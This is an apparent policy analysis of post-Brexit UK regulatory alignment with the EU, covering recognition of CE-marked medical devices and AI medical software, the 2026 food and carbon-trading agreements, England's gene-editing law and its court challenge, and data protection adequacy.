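### The consultation of February to April 2026

In November 2024 the MHRA asked for views on its lighter check and received 287 responses, many from firms that wanted no check at all. On 16 February 2026 the MHRA launched a second consultation. In the launch statement its chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, called long-term certainty over the CE mark the industry's "number one request".

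That consultation depended on a distinction between two ways of using another regulator's work. Under recognition, a regulator accepts the other's decision as its own. Under reliance, it gives the other's assessment significant weight but still makes a decision itself and answers for it. The MHRA made three proposals:

1. Devices with certificates under the old EU directives would keep access for as long as the EU allowed them. The British date was June 2028 and the EU date for many of them was December 2028, so for six months a hospital in Dublin or Belfast could have bought a new hearing aid or ventilator that one in Manchester could not.
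2. Devices that met the newer EU regulations would have access indefinitely, with no British review. The MHRA asked whether this should cover all of them, or only those that Britain did not put in a higher risk class than the EU did.
3. If the answer was the narrower one, the remaining devices would go through a reliance route. An approved body would confirm the EU approval and the British risk class, then read the maker's plan for monitoring the device in use and up to five years of safety data.

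The third proposal would have put the heaviest burden on some of the products that the EU considers least risky. Some devices are class I in the EU, where the maker may declare compliance without an outside test, but class IIa in Great Britain. These devices would have had no EU certificate for an approved body to rely on, so they would have needed the full UKCA process.

The government announced on 21 October 2026 that it will indefinitely accept devices that meet the current EU regulations and keep the UKCA route open as an alternative. Healthcare Today's *Government confirms indefinite recognition of CE-marked medical devices* (2026) reports that devices already approved for the EU market will need no additional approval. This appears to leave the third proposal without a purpose. Devices with the older certificates will have access until the EU's transition ends.

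The decision was less popular than the industry's welcome suggested. Of 1,056 responses, 608 supported recognition for all the devices in question, 102 preferred the narrower version and 335 opposed it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026). Seven of the nine patient groups that replied opposed broad recognition. They worried about safety oversight and about who would be accountable if no British body had reviewed a device.

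Parliament still has to pass the legislation. The MHRA wants it in place before June 2028, when the first of the current deadlines passes. Its *Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) economic growth goals* set an earlier target of April 2027.

### What the regulator cannot see

The MHRA itself set out the facts behind the patient groups' concern. It has no access to the audit reports, supplier checks and technical file reviews that EU notified bodies keep for the devices they certify, and it has no agreement with EU authorities to share safety concerns routinely. If a CE-marked device fails in a British hospital, the agency may need more time to investigate, and it admits in the consultation document that "recalls or corrections may happen slower".

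HSE has a similar problem with chemicals, but a device regulator needs the information more urgently because patients may already have a faulty implant in their bodies.

Britain has some device safety rules of its own. Since June 2025 manufacturers have had stronger duties to monitor their devices in use and report problems in Great Britain, and these apply to CE-marked devices too. A manufacturer that loses its EU certificate must also tell the MHRA and stop selling the device. The agency is considering further powers to demand information from manufacturers. The health department's *New rules to tackle medical device shortages* (DHSC, 2026) proposed on 2 December that manufacturers should also have to give earlier warning of shortages in Great Britain. The EU has had a similar duty since January 2025.

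This kind of national rule is more durable than a second approval. It adds some cost, but firms do not have to repeat a test before selling, and the regulator gets information about British patients that no EU body collects for it.

It is hard to say what a separate British review would have added, because nobody has published a count of the faults that approved bodies found in devices notified bodies had already passed. Any such count would be small, since there were so few reviews. The government expects recognition to reduce duplication and the risk of shortages but gave no estimate of the savings, so there is no equivalent of the £2bn figure for chemicals.

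### A mark that counts on one side only

As with most other manufactured goods, recognition is unilateral, so what a manufacturer has to do depends on which certificate it holds.

| Manufacturer | To sell in Great Britain | To sell in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| German firm with a CE certificate | Register with the MHRA and appoint a UK representative | Nothing further |
| British firm with a CE certificate | Register with the MHRA | Appoint an EU representative |
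| British firm with only a UKCA certificate | Register with the MHRA | Get a notified body's certificate and appoint an EU representative |

A British exporter that buys its certificate from an EU body has roughly the same paperwork as its German competitor, with the home and foreign requirements reversed. It also benefits from Britain's recognition of EU certificates, because one certificate now serves both markets permanently. A small firm that starts at home with a UKCA certificate is worse off, since it must pay for a second certificate to sell in the EU.

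British testing bodies are the clear losers, because most customers do not need a British certificate after the October decision. Larger testing companies could move the work to a branch inside the EU, as BSI, the British standards body, did with its Dutch subsidiary, but the fees and some of the expertise would then leave Britain.

The MHRA plans to reposition UKCA as a specialist route for innovative products, including AI, that no other regulator has approved yet. A company with a new device could then sell to the National Health Service (NHS) first and apply to the EU later. Ministers have also tabled amendments to the Health Bill. The MHRA says that under these, devices on the domestic route could in future need a licence from the agency itself, as medicines do, instead of a certificate from a third party. This would build up expertise inside the regulator, but a British licence would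 still not allow a company to sell in the EU.

Even on that route, the mark may disappear from products. The government intends to drop the requirement to print UKCA on devices once the law requires each one to carry a unique identification code, which looks like a barcode. MHRA's *Response to international reliance, UKCA marking and in vitro diagnostic devices consultation* (2025) argues that the code will make devices easier to trace. The British assessment would continue without the printed mark.

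Firms still face some British costs after recognition. In January 2026 MPs debated raising the fee for registering a device with the MHRA to £300 and adding a recurring fee of the same amount. One speaker complained that the government had published no impact assessment (Parallel Parliament, *Draft Medical Devices (Fees Amendment) Regulations 2026 Debate*, 2026). At a 10% margin, a £300 fee equals the profit on £3,000 of sales. That is negligible for a maker of hip joints, but it could matter to a supplier with hundreds of rarely ordered surgical instruments, depending on how the MHRA groups them for charging.

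### Relying on approvals from further away

The MHRA is also preparing reliance routes for devices approved outside the EU by the regulators of the United States, Canada and Australia, which it considers comparable to itself. An approved body would review the foreign approval and check that the device meets British requirements, such as English labels and a monitoring plan, without repeating the whole assessment.

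The American part is the most contested. Most devices reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows, often without new clinical trials, that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The MHRA first planned to exclude software and permanent implants cleared this way. After the 2024 consultation, it decided to include them if the maker can show "entire equivalence", meaning that the product matches the older one biologically, technically and clinically.

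Of the 287 people and organisations that replied, 59% supported the wider scope and 19% opposed it. Some critics thought entire equivalence was so hard to prove that few firms would use the route, while others wanted more clinical evidence for implants and closer scrutiny of software that contains AI.

An American firm with a CE certificate will ignore these routes, because the CE mark lets it sell in Britain with no review. The routes are useful for a device that has American approval but not yet European approval, which has become more common as the EU MDR has made certification slower and more expensive. Britain could offer patients such devices sooner than the EU does. The routes are not yet open, so it is unknown whether many firms will use them for a market of Britain's size.

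For medicines, the MHRA has since January 2024 run an International Recognition Procedure for drugs that a trusted regulator has approved. The trusted regulators include those of the EU, the United States, Japan, Switzerland, Canada, Australia and Singapore. The MHRA aims to decide within 60 days in simple cases and 110 days in more complex ones. Despite its name, the procedure is a form of reliance rather than recognition, because the MHRA still makes its own decision.

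A quick review does not guarantee quick access. The Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, looked at drugs that the European Commission authorised in the year to December 2023. The MHRA had approved four of them sooner than the EU and 56 later, and by March 2024 it had not approved another eight. Britain already had a shortened procedure for following EU decisions then, but a regulator that waits for another's decision will nearly always approve drugs later. It also cannot review an application that the company has not sent, and companies tend to apply first where they expect to sell most. These figures are from before the new procedure opened, so they do not show whether it has reduced the delays it was meant to address.

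### Switzerland loses its device agreement

Switzerland reached the same position as Britain without departing from EU rules. Its mutual recognition agreement with the EU covered devices, and it had rewritten its device law to be equivalent to the EU MDR when that regulation took effect.

The agreement still needed an update to refer to the new regulation, and the EU would not update it while a wider treaty on EU-Swiss relations remained unsigned. On 26 May 2021, the day the EU MDR took effect, the Swiss government broke off talks on that treaty. Mutual recognition of medical devices ended the same day, although the agreement continued to cover many other products.

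Swiss manufacturers then had to appoint a representative in the EU, name an importer and change their labels. Swiss Medtech, the industry association, put the cost at 114 million francs initially and 75 million francs a year afterwards, about 2% and 1.4% of the sector's exports to the EU. These are a lobby group's estimates, but the scale is plausible. The extra cost was a nuisance for large exporters but did not shut them out. It would have been a far heavier burden for a small firm with a few thousand francs of German sales.

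Switzerland responded much as Britain has. It kept accepting CE-marked devices unilaterally, because its hospitals needed them, and asked foreign makers to appoint a Swiss representative. Some products still became harder to get, because not every supplier thought it worthwhile to appoint one for a country of nine million people. So in November 2022 the Swiss parliament instructed the government to also admit devices approved outside Europe, chiefly those approved by the American regulator. Like the British plan, this was meant to reduce dependence on the EU a little without building a full national approval system.

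The package of treaties that Switzerland and the EU finished negotiating at the end of 2024 would restore mutual recognition for medical devices, which the EU has refused to Britain. Switzerland had already copied the text of EU rules when it lost access, which confirms that copying the rules is not enough to keep access.

### AI-enabled devices

The MHRA's hopes for the British route depend heavily on AI. Software counts as a medical device in both Britain and the EU if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, so a program that looks for tumours on a scan needs the same kind of approval as a scanner. An earlier British consultation proposed a definition of software from EU guidance, and 83% of the 208 people who answered that question supported it, according to *Chapter 10 software as a medical device*.

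The two sets of rules differ mainly in how much outside checking they require. Under the EU MDR, software that provides information doctors use to diagnose or treat patients is in class IIa at least, and in class III if a wrong decision could kill someone. Its maker must have it assessed by a notified body. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, adds further duties for AI devices that need this assessment. Britain's 2002 regulations have no equivalent software rule, and much medical software can still go into class I on the maker's own declaration.

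A British company could thus self-certify an AI tool and sell it to the NHS, but would need an independent certificate to sell the same tool in Germany. This helps young firms, which can earn money and collect evidence before paying for certification. It also means a weaker check for patients, unless the hospital does its own.

The British rules are meant to become stricter, but nobody has published the new version. The draft regulations of May 2026 did not change the software provisions, and the law firm DAC Beachcroft presumed that the MHRA was waiting for a national commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare. The commission published its recommendations on 10 September (MHRA, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, 2026), and the government replied on 6 October. The MHRA accepted 44 of the recommendations, according to *Indefinite recognition of CE-marked devices*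 by InnoScot Health, which helps NHS Scotland develop new products. InnoScot expects the recommendations to create many opportunities for innovation.

Foreign regulators will set the standard for most of the AI that British hospitals buy. A program with a CE mark has met the stricter European rule and will need no British review. One with American clearance may be able to use the reliance route. The United States had cleared more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices by 2025, the great majority through 510(k). The MHRA has worked with its American and Canadian counterparts since 2021 on shared principles for developing such products, so it has an alternative to following the EU or acting alone.

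So the British and EU rules on medical AI have diverged, but the products on sale have probably diverged much less. The difference in rules matters for software that a British firm makes mainly for the NHS, which is also where the MHRA most wants its own route to succeed. The agency's lack of access to EU files is a more serious problem for software than for a device such as a hip joint, which stays the same after approval. A developer may update an AI tool several times a year, and the notified body that reviews the significant changes has no routine duty to tell the MHRA what it found.

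## Food standards and carbon trading: separate rules given up by treaty

Britain can accept an EU-approved pacemaker without asking the EU, but only the EU can drop checks on British cheese in Calais. In November 2026 Britain agreed to follow EU food and farming rules as they change, in return for an end to routine checks, and it made a similar bargain on carbon trading. Ministers moved back towards EU rules on chemicals and medical devices by their own decision, which a later government could reverse, but to undo the food and carbon agreements it would have to leave a treaty.

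### Border costs without a change in the rules

Sanitary and phytosanitary (SPS) rules protect people, animals and plants from disease and contamination. Great Britain kept nearly all of the EU's SPS rules when it left the single market, but from January 2021 the EU treated its food as imports from a non-member country. Before then, a cheese maker in Somerset could sell to shops in Lyon on the same terms as one in Normandy. Now a vet had to sign an Export Health Certificate for each consignment, confirming that the cheese met rules Britain had copied from the EU, and EU border staff could hold the lorry and take samples.

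According to the Cabinet Office's *‘Cutting Costs’ (European Partnership) Bill* (2026), the certificate costs up to £200 per consignment. In unusually bad cases, when border staff sample a whole load, delays and spoiled produce can add £1,400 to a shipment of salmon, £1,200 to a load of cheese and £440 to a load of apples.

The certificate costs much the same whatever the goods are worth. A £200 charge is 0.4% of the value of a lorry carrying £50,000 of one cheese, but 20% of a £1,000 order for a delicatessen, which is twice the profit at a 10% margin. Mixed loads cost more to certify. The government summary reproduced in the Fresh Produce Consortium's *Government Releases Preliminary Information on EU / UK SPS Deal* (2025) estimated that removing the certificates could save thousands of pounds on a single lorry of assorted animal products. Some trade stopped completely because the EU does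 not admit fresh sausages, burgers or seed potatoes from Great Britain.

The same summary reports that food exports to the EU fell 21% between 2018 and 2024, while imports from the EU fell 7%. The pandemic and other shocks in those years may have caused some of the drop. But the larger fall in exports is consistent with a border effect, because the EU checked British food from the first day, while Britain put off its own checks for about three years and was still phasing them in during 2025. The Cabinet Office also cites a survey of 600 small and medium-sized food manufacturers, in which 55% of those exporting to the EU blamed border requirements for lower profits.

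### England's gene-editing law

The rules on gene editing are the clearest example of food rules that ministers deliberately changed. EU law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) covers any organism whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally. These organisms need a safety assessment before sale, and food made from them must be labelled and traceable. The GMO rules applied to gene editing even when it made only a small change that a breeder might have reached by crossing plants for years.

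The Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023 took many of these organisms out of the GMO rules in England. An organism counts as "precision bred" if the changes that biotechnology made to it are stable, so that its offspring inherit them, and could also have come from traditional breeding. The developer sends a notice to the government, an expert committee reports on whether the organism meets the definition, and the minister confirms its status. The Food Standards Agency assesses the risks of the less familiar products case by case and lets the rest through as it would conventional food. Developers must put their products on public registers, but nobody has to label the food.

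England had allowed field trials of such plants since 2022. Regulations that opened the way to their sale came into force in November 2025, making England the first country in Europe to permit this, according to The Grocer. The regulations cover only plants. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland kept the GMO rules, so the same wheat can be treated as an ordinary crop in Northumberland and as a GMO across the Scottish border.

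The new freedom created problems for farmers who did not want to use it. In *Beyond GM & Ors v Secretary of State*, Johnson (2026), the High Court judge who heard their challenge, recorded the evidence of Joseph Wookey, whose family runs a 2,000-hectare organic farm in Wiltshire. Organic certification requires a farm to keep GMOs out of its whole supply chain. Under the old rules, a neighbour had to give public notice before releasing a GMO, and seed and feed carried labels. Wookey said that without the notices and labels he could lose his certification and his access to the EU and Northern Ireland markets. Patrick Holden, who makes organic cheese in West Wales and exports it to the EU, had the same worry about animal feed, although the English law does not apply where he farms. Defra's witness replied that registers gave the necessary information at the start of the chain and that farmers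 could plant buffer strips against cross-pollination.

On 4 June 2026 the court held that the government had made the regulations unlawfully. The farming minister, Daniel Zeichner, had believed that he could require labels only on seed. The Act also allowed him to require traceability all the way to the shop, but he never properly considered that option because officials had advised him wrongly. The court ruled on how he made the decision and did not find gene-edited food unsafe.

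The judge left open what should happen to the regulations, and Case (2026), in *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing*, reported that the court would return to the question in November. GMWatch, a site that campaigns against GM food, reported in *Court papers reveal Defra's secret bid* that a new farming minister decided on 23 June, 11 days after taking office, to keep the policy unchanged. Defra used that decision to argue that quashing the regulations would achieve little. The claimants have begun a second case against the decision.

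The ruling also came at a bad time for British negotiators, who were asking the EU to let England keep its law under the food treaty. Clarke (2026), in *High Court ruling on gene editing puts SPS deal at risk*, thought it could weaken their position. The EU had agreed in 2025 to consider a short list of exceptions on three conditions, set out in CITP's *EU’s greenlight on the new gene-editing regulation* (2026): an exception must not mean lower standards than the EU's, must not hinder the sale of EU goods in Britain, and must not let goods into the EU that break its rules. A system with no labels on food was hard to reconcile with the first condition.

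By then the EU was loosening its own law. On 17 June 2026, 13 days after the ruling, the European Parliament gave final approval to a regulation on gene-edited plants that will apply from 2028. Plants with changes that conventional breeding could have produced will count as conventional. Developers must register these plants and label the seed, but food made from them needs no label. Plants with more extensive changes will stay under the GMO rules.

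The gap between the two laws has become much narrower without England giving way. The main remaining difference is that the EU sets a numerical limit on the changes to a plant, while England applies a looser test of whether traditional breeding could have produced the same result. A plant with many small edits could pass England's test and still be a GMO in the EU.

The food treaty protects England's law only until October 2029, less than four years after the regulations took effect. Developing a new crop variety usually takes longer than that, so a breeder who starts now has good reason to work to the EU's limit from the beginning. A coalition of plant breeders, farmers and food businesses has also asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike down the new EU regulation, according to GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*. If the challenge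 succeeds, England could have to put its edited crops back under the old GMO rules when the treaty's protection ends.

Britain won a lasting exemption that lets it keep assessing cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells. The EU probably found this easier to concede than an exemption for gene-edited wheat, because the assessments take place inside a regulator and a company would still need EU approval to sell the meat in France. Gene-edited wheat goes into the same silos as other wheat, and nobody can tell it apart in a bag of flour without records.

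### Two carbon markets, two prices

In carbon trading, Britain hardly departed from the EU's design. An emissions trading scheme (ETS) caps the greenhouse gases that power stations, heavy industry and airlines may emit. The government issues allowances up to that cap, each covering one tonne, and firms trade them. A firm that can cut its emissions cheaply does so and sells its spare allowances to one that cannot. Britain took part in the EU's scheme until the end of 2020 and then opened its own.

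The British carbon price was lower than the EU's. The prices differed because firms could not use allowances from one scheme to cover emissions in the other, so each price depended on its own scheme's cap and on how much the firms in that scheme wanted to emit. A single large trade can also move the price further in a smaller market, which has fewer buyers and sellers.

A low carbon price saves money for the firms that pay it, but it gives them less reason to cut emissions and reduces what the government earns from auctioning allowances. Energy UK, the energy industry's trade body, estimated the lost revenue at between £3.5bn and £8bn over one parliament.

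### How the EU's border charge turned a price gap into a cost

In January 2026 the EU began charging for the carbon emitted in producing some imports, including steel, aluminium and electricity. This Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) is meant to stop companies from moving production to countries with weaker climate rules. The importer pays the EU's carbon price on those emissions, less any carbon price the producer has already paid at home. For British goods, the charge is therefore the gap between the EU and UK carbon prices.

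Suppose making a tonne of steel causes two tonnes of emissions, and an allowance costs £45 in Britain and £60 in the EU. These prices are invented, and the example leaves out the free allowances that both schemes give to some industries.

| Where a British mill sells a tonne of steel | Cost of allowances | EU border charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, separate schemes | £90 | none | £90 |
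| EU, separate schemes | £90 | £30 | £120 |
| Britain, linked schemes | £120 | none | £120 |
| EU, linked schemes | £120 | none | £120 |

Once the border charge exists, the lower British carbon price doesn't help exporters. The carbon cost of steel sold to the EU is £120 either way, and with separate schemes £30 of it goes to the EU instead of possibly going to the British Treasury. But linking the schemes makes steel sold in Britain more expensive to produce, so a firm with no EU customers loses the lower carbon price and saves nothing at the border.

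Energy UK expected British exporters to face £800m of these charges between 2026 and 2030. It estimated a much larger loss from electricity exports, at between £900m and £2.4bn a year. If the charge makes British power harder to sell abroad, wind farms have to switch off on days when they produce more than Britain can use. The wide range shows how uncertain the estimate is, and Energy UK's members stand to gain from linking.

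Britain planned to respond with its own border charge from January 2027, according to the UK Trade and Business Commission's *The UK-EU ETS Agreement*. Britain and the EU would then have taxed each other's steel despite having nearly identical schemes. Linking the schemes avoids this, because allowances become interchangeable and the two prices merge. The Cabinet Office says the link will exempt about £6.5bn of British exports from the EU charge.

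Linking also has benefits unrelated to the border. The consultancy Frontier Economics calculated that a single carbon market would save traders about €770m in transaction costs between 2026 and 2030 and make prices steadier. Firms on the EU side would receive €420m of those savings, which helps to explain why the EU was willing to link. The Cabinet Office also cites independent forecasts that the British price would have risen above the EU's if the schemes had stayed apart. If those forecasts are right, British firms selling at home would have lost their lower carbon price even without linking.

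### What Britain agreed in November 2026

Britain and the EU announced both agreements at their summit on 20 November 2026 and published the texts six days later. The carbon markets are due to link on 1 January 2028 and the common food area to start on 1 March. *UK–EU SPS and ETS agreements* (Fella, 2026), a briefing for MPs, explains that the texts are still drafts and that neither agreement can enter into force until both sides have ratified the two of them and a third, on a youth exchange scheme. The two sides could apply the food and carbon agreements provisionally before then.

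If, after 2028, the EU wants to lower the limit on a pesticide residue in apples, British officials can comment while the EU prepares the rule, a role the government calls "decision-shaping". Britain has no vote when the member states and the European Parliament decide, and it then has to bring the new limit into its own law.

If Britain does not agree, the EU may take "appropriate temporary measures", which might mean bringing back checks on British apples. An independent arbitration tribunal settles disputes, and the EU's Court of Justice has a role in interpreting any EU law at issue. If one side ignores a ruling, the other can suspend parts of the food agreement, the carbon agreement or the 2020 trade treaty. In principle, a dispute about apples could therefore affect trade in goods unrelated to farming. This is closer to the Swiss arrangement than to Northern Ireland's, because Britain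 can refuse but may face countermeasures if it does.

A side that ends the food agreement in its first ten years must also pay the other's costs of rebuilding the border posts and checks that the agreement made unnecessary. If the tribunal confirms a serious and continuous breach, the side at fault pays instead. At least two British general elections will fall within those ten years. A new government that wanted its own food rules back would have to pay those costs and accept the return of certificates, and the youth scheme would end at the same time.

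The agreements need an Act of Parliament, and the government introduced the *European Partnership Bill* on 26 November. The bill would give ministers two main powers. They could write British regulations to carry out an EU rule, or designate an EU regulation or decision so that it takes effect in Britain as it stands. Unless ministers provide otherwise, a designated rule would apply as the EU amends it "from time to time", so MPs could have fewer occasions to look at later amendments.

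Two other clauses go beyond what food standards and carbon trading require. One allows ministers to extend an EU rule to cases the treaty does not cover, if this makes the law more consistent or reduces costs. The other allows them to bring future treaties under the same system. Both powers make sense for officials who would otherwise run two sets of rules, but they also make further alignment easier.

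### Testing the government's estimates

The government expects the food agreement to add up to £5.1bn a year to the economy by 2040 and the carbon link up to £3.8bn. Together, these sums equal a little over 0.2% of the economy that officials project for that year. Both figures rest on methods officials published in May 2025, eighteen months before there was a final text.

For food, consultants interviewed firms and estimated how much border requirements add to the cost of each type of product. Officials then judged which of those costs a treaty could remove. According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Methodology Note*, the removable costs came to 3.0 percentage points on exports to the EU and 5.9 points on imports from it. In a model of world trade, these reductions raised British GDP by up to 0.14% in the long run, which would be £3.6bn in an economy the size of Britain's in 2023.

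The larger reduction, on imports, is the weak point because it assumes that Britain would otherwise have introduced all its planned checks on EU food, which it had repeatedly postponed. When officials counted only the saving on exports, the gain was "significantly lower", but they did not publish the number. The Growth Commission's *EU Reset growth claims ‘based on flawed assumptions and bogus calculations’* (2026) is right that Britain could have dropped its own import checks without a treaty, but doing so would not have removed any certificates for British exporters.

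The Cabinet Office's other headline figure, a 16% rise in agricultural exports to the EU, comes from a separate model. According to Defra's *Methodology Note* (2025), the model covers the volume of major commodities such as cereals, meat and dairy. It leaves out horticulture, so the figure excludes the apples in the Cabinet Office's examples of border costs. Defra also converted costs per load into a percentage of value, which makes the calculation possible but hides the heavier burden on small orders. The method may therefore understate the gain for small producers. It may also understate the gain for sausage makers whose exports stopped, because a ban has no cost per load to measure.

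A 16% rise would not fully reverse the earlier fall. If exports fell from 100 to 79, in line with the government's 21% figure, a 16% rise would bring them back to about 92. The two percentages cover different ranges of goods, so this is only a rough guide.

The carbon estimate is less reliable. The UK Government's *Methodology note* (2025) describes a model in which the British price first rises to the EU's level and the two sides then cut emissions by a further 5% together. Officials chose the 5% as an illustration, not as a policy. British firms gain because they can buy allowances from EU firms that can cut emissions more cheaply. Officials estimated that linking would be better by 0.1% of GDP than Britain making the same total cut on its own.

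That comparison matters because someone who would rather Britain cut its emissions less would not count the benefit at all. The £3.8bn is also imprecise, because it is a rounded 0.1% of a projected economy of £3.81tn. If the true result were anywhere between 0.05% and 0.15%, the gain could be between £1.9bn and £5.7bn.

The model also left out the border charge, the main reason for linking, so the estimate could be too low. But it did not count what British firms would pay EU firms for allowances, which could make the estimate too high. Officials also modelled a 10% cut and found a proportionally larger gain, which suggests that the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

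Neither figure comes from a full cost-benefit analysis. The food estimate leaves out the cost of adjusting to new rules, and neither model includes payments to the EU, which the House of Lords European Affairs Committee considered in its report on dynamic alignment.

Opponents start from the cost of regulation and reach very different answers. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, one witness put the long-run cost of aligning food rules at about £15bn in lost opportunities, after allowing for easier trade. The Growth Commission, a free-market research group, estimates a far larger net loss from the whole reset of relations with the EU. It says the government ignored reforms that Britain can no longer make, heavier controls on food from outside the EU, and the reaction of other trading partners. The last two are real gaps. Defra assumed that trade costs with the rest of the world would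 not change, and accepted that higher costs would reduce that trade.

Much of the argument rests on the estimated £15bn in savings, which depends on reforms that Britain would have made. Since 2021 the main example in food has been gene editing, which reached the market in one of the four nations, lost in court within seven months and now has an EU counterpart. A government could have gone further after 2028, but nothing in the record suggests savings on that scale.

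### Supermarkets, farmers and Parliament

Morrisons, Tesco, Asda, Lidl, the Co-op and M&S all support the food agreement, according to the Cabinet Office. They buy from both the EU and British farms, so they gain in both directions. UK Steel, Energy UK and the CBI, the main employers' organisation, back the carbon link. These supporters are mostly the companies with the largest direct savings, so we can infer little from their support about firms that never trade with the EU.

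Farmers are more divided. Livestock and dairy farmers who export will save on certificates, and the organic farmers who went to court would like the EU's stricter approach to labels and traceability. Arable farmers have more to lose. Morrison (2026), in *Has agri-food innovation taken a bullet?*, reports that Britain will no longer be able to approve pesticides or reform pesticide rules independently once it aligns fully with the EU. Critics fear that this will hold back new crop protection products as well as gene-edited crops. The agreement includes a transition period for pesticides, but a grower who sells only to British mills would eventually follow EU pesticide rules without saving anything on certificates. David Collins's objection that alignment burdens firms which never export applies most strongly to such growers.

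The Conservatives object mainly on democratic grounds, because Britain will follow laws on which it has no vote. The Prosperity Institute, a think tank, makes a similar case. Nobody will know how far early consultation makes up for the lack of a vote until the EU first passes a rule that Britain has argued against.

The House of Lords European Affairs Committee took no side on the change, which it called "fundamental", but was concerned with whether Britain has the staff and procedures to make alignment work. It published its report a week before the summit, after 70 written submissions and 13 evidence sessions. The committee wants a properly funded system across government departments to spot EU proposals early, with a role for British diplomats in Brussels, and timely discussion with the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Parliament would need its own arrangements for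 checking hundreds of measures a year.

Until now, when British officials missed an EU proposal, the only effect was that British law fell behind EU law. After 2028, British farmers will have to follow the resulting rule, even though nobody in London tried to change it while there was still time.

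## Data protection: divergence within limits set by the EU

The food treaty will oblige Britain to copy EU rules as they change. The EU is less strict about personal data, where British law may differ from EU law as long as it protects people about as well. Britain used this freedom in 2025 to loosen some rules, after dropping bolder plans, and the EU renewed its approval of British data protection six months later.

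### What an adequacy decision does

Personal data is any information about an identifiable person, such as a customer's address or an employee's sick leave. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts sending it abroad, because otherwise a company could escape the rules by moving its records. The restriction lifts if the European Commission issues an adequacy decision, which is a finding that a country "ensures an adequate level of data protection". Data can then flow there "without further obstacles", as the European Commission (2025) explained when it renewed Britain's adequacy decision.

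Britain's data protection has to be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, but its rules can be different. The Commission alone decides whether the protection is equivalent, and there is no joint tribunal like the one in the food treaty. Britain lets data flow to the EU under its own decision.

Britain's first adequacy decision, adopted in June 2021, was set to expire after four years. No other country's decision has an expiry date, but the Commission can suspend or repeal any decision if protection falls, and the EU's Court of Justice can annul one. In 2015 and 2020 the court struck down two arrangements for sending data to the United States, largely because of American surveillance. A country's intelligence laws can therefore cause its companies to lose access to data from the EU.

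Without adequacy, most firms would use standard contractual clauses, template contracts in which the recipient promises EU-level protection. A Leeds company that runs payroll for a Dutch employer needs no such contract today. If Britain lost adequacy, the two firms would have to sign one and check that British law allowed the Leeds company to keep its promises.

### From a new direction to limited changes

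Britain copied the GDPR into domestic law as the UK GDPR. In September 2021 the Johnson government published *Data: a new direction*, a consultation on loosening it. Ministers considered abolishing the general limit on decisions made entirely by computer and letting organisations charge people who asked to see their own data. Officials valued the proposals at £1.04bn over ten years. When an MP asked whether that figure allowed for the loss of adequacy, ministers replied that the analysis covered different scenarios but they still needed information on trade, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection*.

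Ministers gave up both ideas the next year, but their Data Protection and Digital Information Bill still diverged considerably from EU rules. The culture department's *Impact Assessment* (DCMS, 2023) estimated the bill's net value at £4.7bn. The bill failed to pass before the 2024 election, and the new government replaced it with a narrower one, which became the Data (Use and Access) Act on 19 June 2025.

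| Earlier proposal | Result in the 2025 Act |
|---|---|
| Charge for access requests | Dropped, but organisations need only make "reasonable and proportionate" searches |
| Abolish the general limit on automated decisions | Softened: allowed with safeguards, except for most uses of sensitive data |
| Narrow the definition of personal data | Dropped |
| Replace data protection officers with a senior manager and cut record-keeping | Dropped |
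| Make the regulator take account of ministers' priorities | Dropped |
| Abolish the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and cameras | Dropped |

The largest change concerns automated decisions. Previously a lender could let software reject a loan application only in a few cases, such as when the applicant had consented. Now it can do so more freely, but it must tell the applicant about the decision, let them argue their case and provide a human review if they ask for one. The old limits mostly remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

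The Act also lists "recognised legitimate interests", such as detecting crime or protecting national security. A firm that relies on one of these no longer has to weigh its interest against the individual's. *Draft UK adequacy decision*, by the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, objects that this permits disproportionate uses of data, including commercial ones. Under British guidance, the use must still be necessary and proportionate.

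These changes save firms little. The *Data (Use and Access) Act enactment impact assessment* from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) estimates that firms will save £31m a year on compliance, within a range of £11m to £62m. More than half of the saving comes from relaxing rules outside the GDPR on consent for cookies and similar tools.

### Why ministers retreated

Fear of losing adequacy was a large part of the explanation. When peers debated the earlier bill, Lord Vaux said that "many, if not most" of them had raised the risk (Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*). In October 2024 a Lords committee told ministers that reform "must not jeopardise the UK's adequacy status" (UK Parliament's *British businesses and NHS face huge extra costs*). That month, DSIT's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2024) described a "do maximum" option with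 further data protection reforms, but the government did not choose it.

The first decision was due to expire on 27 June 2025, and the Commission extended it by six months so that Britain could finish its reforms. Parliament therefore completed the Act under added pressure, knowing that the Commission would examine it almost immediately.

But some of the dropped proposals would have brought little benefit even without that risk. A British firm that sells to people in the EU must follow the EU's GDPR for those customers regardless of British law, so a looser British version would often have given it a second rulebook to manage. Britain's own contract for sending data abroad ran into this problem, an example of the Brussels effect. According to the UK government's *Phase 2 Evaluation of the implementation of IDTAs*, larger businesses that operated in the EU preferred the EU's clauses with a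 British addendum because one type of contract was easier to use.

These motives are hard to separate, and the 2024 change of government also matters. Adequacy probably counted most for proposals that affected the regulator's independence, which the EU examines closely. The plan to replace data protection officers might have disappointed businesses even if the EU had accepted it.

### The renewal and its critics

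The Commission published its draft decision in July 2025 and adopted the final one in December. The final decision runs until 27 December 2031, with a review after four years. A parallel decision covers police data. The new decision covers data used for immigration control, which the 2021 decision left out because of a legal dispute over people's rights (*Commission Renewed Adequacy Decisions for Data Transfers to the UK*, in the European criminal law journal eucrim). Britain had added safeguards to that part of its law in 2022 and 2024.

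Before adopting the decision, the Commission had to seek a non-binding opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. In *Opinion 26/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025), the board welcomed the "continuing alignment" and noted that Britain had planned to diverge but had eventually made "limited changes". It was also pleased that ministers had dropped the plans for the regulator and the biometrics commissioner.

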